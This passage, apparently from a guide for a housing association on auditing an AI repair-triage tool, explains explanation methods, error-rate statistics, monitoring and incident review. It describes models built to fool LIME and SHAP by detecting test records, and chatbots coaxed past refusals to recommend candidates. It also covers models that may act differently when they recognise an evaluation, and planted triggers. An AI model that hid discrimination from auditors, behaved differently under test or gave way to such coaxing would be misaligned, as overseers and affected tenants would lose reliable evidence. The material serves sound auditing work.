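4. It fits a linear formula *g* to the model's scores *f* by making Σ *π*(*x*′)[*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + *Ω*(*g*) as small as possible, where *x*′ is an altered copy, *π* is its weight and *Ω* is a penalty for using many variables.

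The result is a coefficient for each variable, which shows how the score changes with that variable in the neighbourhood of this applicant.

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the variables are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the group. The share of variable *i* is

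*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *F*∖{*i*}</sub> [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the full list of variables, and *S* stands for each subset of *F* that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average score when only the variables in *S* are known. The last bracket is how much that average changes when *i* is also known. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the variables in *S* come before *i*.

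An example model has two variables, income and arrears. The average risk in the reference group is 0.20. To find the value with only income known, the software gives everyone in the group the applicant's income, runs the model again and averages the results, which gives 0.30. With only arrears known, the average is 0.40, and with both known, it is the applicant's own score, 0.70.

| Order in which the variables become known | Income adds | Arrears add |
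|---|---|---|
| Income, then arrears | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Arrears, then income | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two shares add up to 0.50, the gap between the applicant's 0.70 and the group's 0.20. Arrears are the main reason.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, so a model with 14 variables has 16,384 subsets. A version called Kernel SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of subsets. It needs only a reference group and permission to query the model. TreeSHAP quickly calculates exact shares for models made of decision trees, but it needs the model itself, so the vendor usually has to run it.

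A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "with arrears of £300 instead of £900, you would have been accepted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them or get a different result next time. In the strict form, the software looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's decision. This search, too, needs only queries to the model. Counterfactuals are the easiest of the three kinds of explanation to check, because anyone who can submit the altered record can see whether the decision changes.

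LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactuals need only black-box access, but the operator must be able to submit invented records, often thousands of them. A vendor may accept only real applications, charge for each one or forbid systematic testing in its terms. The operator would then depend on whatever the vendor's dashboard shows.

### How the reference group changes the reasons

The vendor could instead compare the same applicant with people referred by a debt-advice charity, most of whom have arrears but better incomes than this applicant. The average risk in this group is 0.40. The risk is 0.60 when only the applicant's income is known, 0.45 when only the arrears are known, and still 0.70 when both are known. The attribution is therefore (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225 for income and (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075 for arrears.

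The main reason has changed from arrears to income, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this applicant scored higher than applicants in general, and the second explains why they scored higher than other people with debts.

Percentages make this harder to notice. Income's share of the total has gone from 40% to 75%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from insurance supervisors, in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. The example doesn't include a reference group, so the customer can't know what the 40% is a share of.

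The label "SHAP" also covers more than one way of treating unknown variables. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows the effect with a removal company's hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. The model is also told whether the applicant is good at lifting, but ignores this. In the example, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men.

For a man who lifts well, one version of SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. This version uses the average score among people who lift well. They are all men, so the average rises from 0.90 to 1.00, and lifting gets part of the credit for a decision it played no role in. Kernel SHAP instead combines this applicant's lifting ability with the sex of randomly chosen people. It gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. Somebody checking for sex discrimination would find the second result far more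 useful, and the first might falsely reassure them.

The second approach creates combinations that never occur in the data, such as a woman who lifts well in this population, and the model's scores for such people may be meaningless. This problem is common because variables like age, length of employment and account balance tend to be correlated. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) still recommend the second approach as the default for tree-based models, with a discussion of the first where variables are closely linked.

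Some dashboards instead report how much each variable contributes to the model's accuracy. *Null importance* (2026) shows that a variable can get a share of the credit even if the full model would be just as accurate without it, because it improves accuracy in smaller sets of variables that lack a better one. An operator that wants to stop collecting sensitive data therefore can't conclude from a positive share that the tool needs that data.

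### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

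The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. For a neural network trained on seven variables about US criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the variables for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data with 20 variables. But some pairs agreed consistently. On images divided into large patches, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

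Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Kernel SHAP was a popular choice, but that isn't evidence that it was right.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and an average score among the variables, so the two can differ even when both are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same variables, then that they use the same reference group and treat unknown variables in the same way. The last step is to check how much error comes from sampling. If the explanations still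 conflict after these checks, the disagreement between them is real.

Even a single method can give unstable rankings when two variables carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable between models and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of variables in order. Suppose a vendor trains its model twice on similar data and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying mainly on income and the other on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to put a different variable first for each version, so keeping the order stable would make it wrong about one of them. The ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it reports the two variables as tied.

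The top factor may therefore change after a routine retraining even if applicants' scores barely move. If the association told one applicant that income was the main reason and told a similar applicant a month later that it was the debt ratio, both statements could be faithful to the model in use at the time.

### How a model can hide what it uses

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated completely while their explanations looked harmless. They exploited the artificial records that both methods create, which are often easy to tell from real ones. Their method puts a detector in front of two models:

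*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real record, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

The combined model *e* applies the discriminatory model *f*, which uses only race or only gender, to records that look real. It applies *ψ*, which uses an innocuous variable, to records that look artificial. LIME and SHAP rely mostly on artificial records, so their explanations largely describe *ψ*.

With one innocent variable, the researchers fooled LIME on every test case in two crime datasets and on 91% of cases in the German credit data. They fooled SHAP on 84% and 100% of cases in the crime datasets and on 85% in the credit data. With two innocent variables, the SHAP rates on the crime datasets fell to 67% and 71%.

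Fooling SHAP also made the discrimination less complete. The detector sometimes misclassified real records as artificial, so the combined model gave the same output as the discriminatory one in only 75% to 91% of real cases. The versions built to fool LIME did so in all of them.

The experiment shows that a model can discriminate even when its explanation looks harmless, but not that any vendor disguises a model this way. A dishonest vendor that runs its own dashboard wouldn't need this method, because it could display false factors. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. Another approach is to query the model only with realistic records, but that requires a second model to generate them, and someone has to validate that model too. The association can instead compare the scores of real applicants from different groups, because the hidden model still discriminates on real records.

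### What an attribution implies about changing an input

Applicants often want to know what they could change. If the dashboard shows that income reduced somebody's risk score, it doesn't follow that a higher income would reduce it further, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Suppose a model's only variable is income. It gives an applicant earning £30,000 a risk of 0.30, and the average risk is 0.50. SHAP's shares must add up to the difference, so income gets −0.20. Income would get the same share whether the model gave somebody earning £31,000 a risk of 0.25 or 0.35, so the attribution doesn't show how a small raise would change the applicant's risk.

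The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the average (completeness) and which treats variables separately when the model does (linearity). SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. Suppose somebody uses only the attribution to judge whether the score rises or falls with income. Call the test's worst-case success rate on rising models its specificity, and on falling models its sensitivity. Then

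specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof applies only to types of model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to simple linear models, where attributions identify the effect of each variable.

This is a worst-case result, and a vendor's model might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding which variables it was sensitive to. LIME and gradient-based methods could do better on simple tables of data, which makes sense because they measure local changes, but no method did much better than chance on images.

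In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues set out when such explanations help. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and remove those that would have given the applicant a different score. They call an explanation uninformative if it doesn't narrow down how the remaining models could treat other people.

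By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the recipient knows the depth has a fixed limit. Collecting explanations for many applicants doesn't solve the problem. The result for shallow trees is also little reassurance about a model that adds up hundreds of them, because the total can be very complicated.

Ordinary counterfactuals have a similar weakness. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough can't be sure about £46,000 unless they know that the model's output doesn't change abruptly. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is always informative, because every smaller change would have left the decision the same. Practical software usually searches by trial and error, so it can't give that guarantee.

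Günther and colleagues still consider explanations reasonable aids for exploring data and finding bugs, though others have argued for using only readable models in important decisions. Their definition is strict. It counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, so someone who has good reason to think that a model is smooth may still learn something from an explanation. A vendor can make explanations more informative by also providing a limit on the model's complexity or on how fast its score can change.

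Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly when an operator has a specific question. To find out whether a higher income would help this applicant, the association can submit the same record with incomes from £25,000 to £50,000 and compare the scores. The results show only how the model responds to changes in the record. If deleting a debt from the form lowers the score, it doesn't follow that the person has become more likely to pay the rent.

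### What to ask about "top factors"

| Question for the vendor | Why the answer matters | What a useful answer might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Which method is it, and which output does it explain? | LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals answer different questions | "TreeSHAP, applied to the predicted probability of arrears" |
| Who is in the reference group? | A different group can change the main reason | "1,000 applicants drawn at random from last year's" |
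| How stable are the factors? | Sampling, linked variables and retraining can all reorder them | "The top two stayed the same in 18 of 20 retrained versions" |
| Did you use the deployed model? | A simpler stand-in may reach its scores differently | "Yes, the same version that produced the score" |
| What counts as one factor? | Splitting or combining variables changes the ranking | "We add up the four variables on payment history" |

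These answers can fit into one paragraph, as Sarpong and Commey show with a worked example for a credit model. They give the 14 variables, the 1,000 reference records and the exact method, and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. They also report that a randomised copy of the model gave clearly different attributions.

If the vendor estimates SHAP values by sampling, the association should ask for the margin of error. Merrick and Taly show how to calculate confidence intervals for these estimates. If income gets 0.20 and arrears 0.30, each with a margin of error of 0.08, their order is uncertain, and a dashboard with only the ranking would not show that uncertainty.

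If the deployed model is slow or belongs to another company, a vendor may train a simpler stand-in to imitate its scores, then explain the stand-in instead. Even if both models give this applicant a score of 0.70, one may rely on income and the other on the debt ratio. Frequent agreement between their scores therefore does not show that they use the same variables.

If the dashboard shows all the SHAP factors and the group's average, the association can check for itself that they add up to the score. If they come to 0.62 for an applicant who scored 0.70, the vendor may have explained another model or version, or used a different scale, and it should be able to say which. A correct total doesn't prove that the factors are right, since many wrong sets of factor values would also add up to 0.70.

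With good answers to these questions, the association could tell the applicant that the tool rated them a higher risk than last year's applicants mainly because of their arrears. It would have to submit a record without the arrears and check the result before telling them that paying off the arrears would get them accepted.

### Why words in a prompt are harder

It may not be possible to divide the repair tool's score of 35 among the words of the tenant's message in the same way. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, and Günther and colleagues limit their results to tables of data.

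It isn't clear what a missing word means. An unknown income can be replaced with another applicant's income, but deleting "next to" from "water is dripping through the kitchen ceiling next to the light" leaves a sentence that no tenant would write. Words also work in combination. "Water" and "light" are harmless separately but dangerous close together, so any division of the score between them is somewhat arbitrary. The software could treat whole phrases as single variables, but somebody has to choose the phrases, and a different choice gives different results.

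Because the language model's score can vary between identical requests, the software would also have to explain an average over repeated runs. Those 11 words have 2,048 subsets, so running each subset 20 times would take 40,960 requests for a single message. Testing only a sample of the subsets would take fewer requests but add error. The probability of the token "35" is not a good substitute for the average score, even where the provider offers it, because a change from 35 to 36 would look like a large effect although it makes no practical difference.

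The tenant's message is also only part of the input. If the association can vary only the tenant's words, it can't measure how much the vendor's hidden instructions or a closed job that the search retrieved affected the score. An attribution might rank "dripping" highest even though the score depended mostly on an instruction about how to treat dripping water.

Attribution methods can disagree even on much simpler language software. Krishna and colleagues also compared the six methods on a small neural network that sorted news articles by topic. For the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods agreed on the word and its rank less than 10% of the time. That network had a fixed output and no hidden instructions, so it lacked several of the difficulties that a language model adds.

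## What can an operator establish by testing and monitoring?

An operator can test a tool without seeing how it works internally. The operator needs permission to submit test cases, people who can judge whether the answers are right, and enough cases to tell a pattern from chance. The results describe how the tool behaves under test conditions, and much of the difficulty is working out whether everyday use is similar.

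### Measuring an error rate

The housing association runs the repair tool on 400 past requests that its surveyors judged urgent, and counts any score below 50 as routine. Twelve of the requests score below 50, a miss rate of 3%.

A different 400 urgent requests might have given 9 misses or 16. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. The Wilson interval, which the US standards agency NIST includes in its statistics handbook, is suitable for small rates:

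(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 misses in 400 tests, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the association repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. If the association receives 5,000 urgent requests a year, the tool could be missing about 85 to 260 of them. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many tests. For example, 48 misses in 1,600 tests would give an interval of 2.3% to 4.0%.

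The formula assumes that the 400 are a random sample of the urgent requests the tool will receive, that the true rate stays constant, and that each test is independent of the others. If 60 of the requests came from one storm, they are likely to succeed or fail together, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. Sending 40 requests ten times each shows how much the score varies between runs, but it doesn't amount to 400 independent tests.

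The formula also relies on the surveyors' judgements being correct. Suppose they had wrongly labelled 8 routine requests as urgent, and the tool had ranked all 8 as routine. Then only 4 of the 12 misses would be real, and the miss rate would be 4 in 392, or 1.0%. Two surveyors should therefore judge each request separately, without seeing the tool's score, and discuss the cases where they differ.

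A tool that scored every request 100 would never miss an emergency, so the association also has to submit requests that its surveyors judged routine and count how many the tool ranks as urgent.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose the association draws 300 requests at random from everything it receives, and the tool makes no dangerous mistake on any of them. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

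*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. At 50,000 requests a year, the result is compatible with as many as 500 dangerous mistakes. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. The association would need 30,000 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to five mistakes a year.

The assumptions are the same as for the Wilson interval. If a vendor advertises "no critical errors in our pilot", the association should ask how many cases the pilot included, how the vendor chose them, and who checked the answers.

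### Comparing two versions of the same request

If tenants who write in broken English get lower scores, the reason may be that they live in different buildings or report different faults. A paired test rules out those explanations by changing only the wording.

The association takes 200 requests, prepares each in fluent and in broken English, and submits both versions. In 176 pairs the tool gives both versions the same rank. It ranks the broken version lower in 18 pairs and higher in 6. McNemar's test uses only the 24 pairs that differ. If the wording made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so the expected split is 12 to 12. With *b* pairs going one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

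(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0

Chance would produce a value at least this large about 1.4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.014), according to an approximation that works better with larger numbers. An exact calculation, which treats the 24 pairs as coin tosses, gives 2.3%. Random variation in a language model's scores can also make a pair differ, but it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it doesn't explain the imbalance.

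The test assumes that the pairs are independent and that the two versions in each pair contain the same facts. A surveyor should check that details such as "next to the light" appear in both. It is better to start with real messages from tenants with limited English and have someone write fluent versions than to ask fluent staff to invent mistakes. The association should also send the two versions close together and in random order, because an update to the tool halfway through the test could otherwise look like an effect of the wording.

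The result is good evidence that the wording affects the ranking, but it doesn't show how. The model may treat broken English as a sign of a less serious problem, the search may have failed to match a misspelt word to the repairs policy, or a filter that looks for "gas" may have missed "gaz". The test also doesn't show which of the two ranks is right. Because it only compares them with each other, it needs no expert labels and is easy to repeat with more cases. Goyal and colleagues found that in fairness audits, testing more cases can matter more than having deeper access.

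A US non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, made a similar comparison when it tested seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 32% of the Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. McNemar's test cannot be run from those percentages alone, because it needs the number of questions that failed only in Spanish and the number that failed only in English. An operator that commissions such a comparison should ask for both counts.

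### What hospitals found when they tested a bought model

The best-known case of customers testing a proprietary model concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. The model was a regression formula, far simpler than a language model, so secrecy was the main obstacle to understanding it.

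*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5, but the study measured 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom added much to what the doctors were already doing.

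In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model had in effect learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

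The same thing could happen with repairs. If a vendor measures a tool's accuracy against how quickly landlords sent a plumber in the past, a tool that reproduces the landlords' mistakes will score well. The association should ask what the vendor counted as the right answer before it compares the vendor's figure with its own.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the AUROC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The Michigan study's large sample gave it a narrow confidence interval (0.62 to 0.64), but that interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling Michigan's patients, so another hospital couldn't use it to predict its own results.

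Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and each customer can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cutoff score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

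| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the measured ones. An operator can't assume either that a vendor's claim is inflated or that it will hold locally.

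The second row matters most to a new customer. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, probably many more. The association could make the same mistake by copying another landlord's rule that everything above 80 is urgent.

The last row shows how much excluding cases can raise the measured detection rate. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has had no blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.699). If the association's test left out messages that the form had cut short, its miss rate would similarly look lower.

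Wong and colleagues also point out that a tool already in use can affect the results of its own test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, which suggests that the effect was limited. A repair tool could have the same problem if surveyors who have seen a score of 90 are more inclined to call the job urgent. The association can avoid this by running the tool for a month before staff see any scores, while they rank requests as usual.

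### Why the test cases may not match real ones

An error rate applies only to the cases, date and scoring rule used to measure it. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In the October test that Gardner describes, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The three chatbots that were in both tests may have improved over the summer, but the questions and the definition of an error also differed, so the two figures don't show how much. Within the October test, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

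The association's 400 requests could be unrepresentative if, for example, they all came from one winter, from tenants who use the web form, or from jobs with complete files. A random sample from a full year of requests is safer than one chosen by someone who picks the interesting cases they remember. Even a perfect sample of last year's requests may not match this year's. Vadlamani and colleagues note that users also change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. Tenants may learn, for example, that the word "emergency" gets a plumber sooner.

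Random samples often miss rare triggers, unusual inputs that cause a failure. Suppose the tool fails whenever a message mentions a particular model of boiler, and one message in 10,000 does. A random sample of 400 requests has only a 4% chance of including such a message, although the association will receive about five a year. A trigger that somebody has planted in a model can be much harder to find. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 8 trillion possible sequences to try.

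Targeted tests help with triggers that people can imagine. The repairs team can write messages, in many wordings, about carbon monoxide, water near electrics, or a tenant whose oxygen equipment has lost power. The association has to report these results separately, because the failure rate on deliberately difficult messages is not an estimate of the everyday error rate.

In a separate test of election chatbots by the US broadcaster NPR, all five at first declined to recommend candidates. After the tester claimed to be in a hurry, four of them produced lists within two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response isn't representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how often chatbots recommend candidates, but the test still showed that the refusals were easy to get around. Anthropic reported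 that people ask Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations. An operator needs both kinds of evidence, since a failure that is rare in normal use may be easy to cause on purpose.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. If it does, even a large and careful test would misrepresent its behaviour in live use. The evidence is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better in a security evaluation because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

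That evaluation involved a model acting alone over many steps, with opportunities to misbehave. The repair tool's model only returns a score and a sentence, so there is less reason to expect it to treat tests differently. But test messages could still be recognisable as tests, for instance if they all come from "1 Test Street" or have no earlier jobs at the address. The tool could also score them differently just because the documents it would normally retrieve are missing.

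The association can reduce the risk by submitting real past requests with realistic addresses and job histories. It can also compare test results with results in live use. If surveyors find that the tool misses 3% of emergencies in the test set but 8% of similar emergencies in the live queue, the test does not represent live use. The comparison won't show whether the model recognised the test or something else differed, but the association doesn't need to know that to decide whether to rely on the test.

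### When the test takes a different route from the product

The same model can behave differently depending on how a request reaches it. Anthropic made this point after McQue (2026) reported the results of the election test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the testers had sent some of their questions to Claude through its API. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API answers with its web answers and found them similar.

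The objection is plausible. Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and software that calls the model through the API doesn't receive those instructions. Companies also deliberately remove safeguards for some tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions, which is standard for such evaluations.

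But even if safeguards were inactive, they might not have corrected the wrong registration deadlines that Claude gave. The testers' word "comparable" doesn't rule out a difference between the API and the website, since someone might use it for error rates of 33% by one route and 25% by the other. A paired test could measure the difference. The testers would send the same questions by both routes on the same day, have somebody score the answers without knowing the route, and count how many were wrong only through the API and how many only on the website.

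The vendor's repair tool calls its model through an API, so testing the model provider's public chatbot would test the wrong route. Even if the association tested the model through the API, it would leave out the vendor's instructions, search and filters. The association should submit its test messages through the web form that tenants use, with the production settings, and read the scores on the screen that staff use. If the vendor offers only a demonstration site for testing, the association should send a few dozen messages through both the site and the tenants' form and compare the results before relying on the site for larger tests.

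### What to monitor

A test shows how the tool behaved when it was tested, so a housing association also has to find out when the results stop applying. Vadlamani and colleagues use six categories from a NIST report on monitoring deployed AI: whether the system still performs its function, whether the surrounding infrastructure works, how people interact with the system, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale effects. The association could cover most of the practical matters with six measures.

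| Measure | How often | What should prompt an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that the tool scores as urgent | Weekly | A week outside the usual range |
| Messages cut short, failed searches, missing scores | Weekly | A rise that lasts more than a few days |
| Fixed set of test messages | Monthly | A difference that a second run confirms |
| Surveyors' check of requests with low scores | Monthly | Any dangerous miss |
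| Scores that staff override | Monthly | A sharp rise, or a fall to almost none |
| Paired tests of wording, and scores by group of tenants | Every six months | A gap larger than the association has agreed to accept |

The intervals in the table are a reasonable starting point for this tool, not a standard. One way to choose them is to calculate how many more urgent requests the tool would miss before the next test if its performance worsened. If the miss rate rose from 3% to 6%, the tool would miss another 150 of the 5,000 urgent requests a year, or 12 to 13 a month. An association that tested only once a year could go most of that year without noticing the change.

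The weekly share of urgent scores costs almost nothing to track because nobody has to judge the right answers. If the share is normally *p*<sub>0</sub> and the association receives *n* requests a week, the usual range is

*p*<sub>0</sub> ± 3 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n*)

With a normal share of 12% and 1,000 requests a week, the range is 8.9% to 15.1%. If nothing changed, chance alone would take the share outside this range only about once in seven years. In practice it will happen more often, because more boilers break in cold weeks. The fixed test messages help to show whether the requests or the tool changed. If the live share rises but the test scores stay the same, the requests have probably changed, whereas if both move, the tool probably has. The association also uses the fixed messages to detect silent updates.

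Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can reveal changes that a single test would miss. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a study that put 12,000 questions to a dozen language models almost every day during the 2024 US election campaign. The traits the models linked to particular candidates shifted over time. For the association, running its fixed messages once a month is enough.

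Checking low scores takes the most work, because missed emergencies are hard to find. Contractors complain when the tool wrongly marks a job as urgent, but a missed emergency stays in the queue and looks like any other routine job. If one in 300 low-scored requests is urgent, a random check of 100 a month will find at least one urgent request in only about 28% of months. Surveyors should therefore concentrate on low-scored messages that mention gas, smoke, electrics or a vulnerable tenant, but still read some others at random, since nobody can list every danger in advance. Complaints and emergency call-outs to jobs already in the queue are also evidence of missed emergencies, though they arrive late.

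Even a full repeat of the original test can miss a serious decline. If the true miss rate doubled to 6%, a new sample of 400 urgent requests would show a statistically significant rise only about half the time. Resubmitting the original 400 is more sensitive to changes in the tool, because the association can use McNemar's test to compare each request's new result with its earlier one. But only new requests can show whether tenants have started reporting problems that the tool handles badly, so a sensible yearly test includes both old and new requests.

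The association should choose its measure for comparing groups of tenants before it sees the results, because a tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another on the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues describe such a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, under which a given score means the same risk in each group.

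Monitoring also depends on who is responsible for it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for outside assessors that includes a chart of responsibilities at each stage of a tool's life. The researchers tried the method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Assessors interview the people involved as well as examining results, which can uncover problems that no error rate would show, such as a monthly report that nobody reads.

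The association should retest, whatever the date, after a new model or version, an edit to the vendor's instructions or filters, a new repairs policy in the document store, or a redesigned web form. It should also retest when it takes over an estate with different buildings or tenants, after any serious missed emergency, and before it gives the scores more influence, for example by letting the tool book contractors without staff involvement. The size of the test can match the change. After a small edit to the instructions, the fixed messages and a few targeted ones may be enough, but a new model needs the full 400. Until the results are in, staff can read every low-scored request that mentions water, gas, smoke or electrics.

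## After a wrong output, can an operator find the cause?

Sooner or later, the association will find a dangerous miss through its monitoring. Suppose a tenant reports a smell of rotten eggs beside the boiler, and the repair tool scores the message 30. The vendor's filter raises the score to 100 for any message that mentions gas, but this tenant didn't use the word. Two days later a neighbour phones the gas emergency service, and an engineer finds a leak.

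The association asks the vendor for the log of that request. The log shows that the tool's search retrieved a 2019 repairs policy, which treats bad smells as a drainage problem to inspect within 20 working days. The association replaced this policy in 2023 but never removed it from the document store. This means the model received the old policy, but the log doesn't show whether the policy affected the score, which might have been 30 even without it.

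### What each level of access permits

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide the investigation of an AI incident into four phases and describe what an investigator can do in each with black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

| Phase | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Inputs, outputs and their timing | Logs, instructions, retrieved documents, tool-call records, settings | Also weights, training data and records of the training run |
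| Preservation | Dated transcripts and the version name the provider reports | Dated copies of the logs, document store and settings | Signed copies of the weights and training data |
| Analysis | Repeated queries, or experiments on a substitute model that imitates the tool | Comparing logs, and replaying the request with parts changed | Tracing behaviour to training examples, comparing weights with an earlier copy, inspecting activations |
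| Reporting | What the tool did, with low confidence about why | A partial reconstruction, stated as probabilities | A causal account, which may be hard to explain to a court |

The association normally has little more than black-box access, but the vendor's log gives it grey-box access to this one request. To preserve the log, it can compute a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and record who handles the file from then on. This takes a few minutes and could matter if the tenant's case reaches court.

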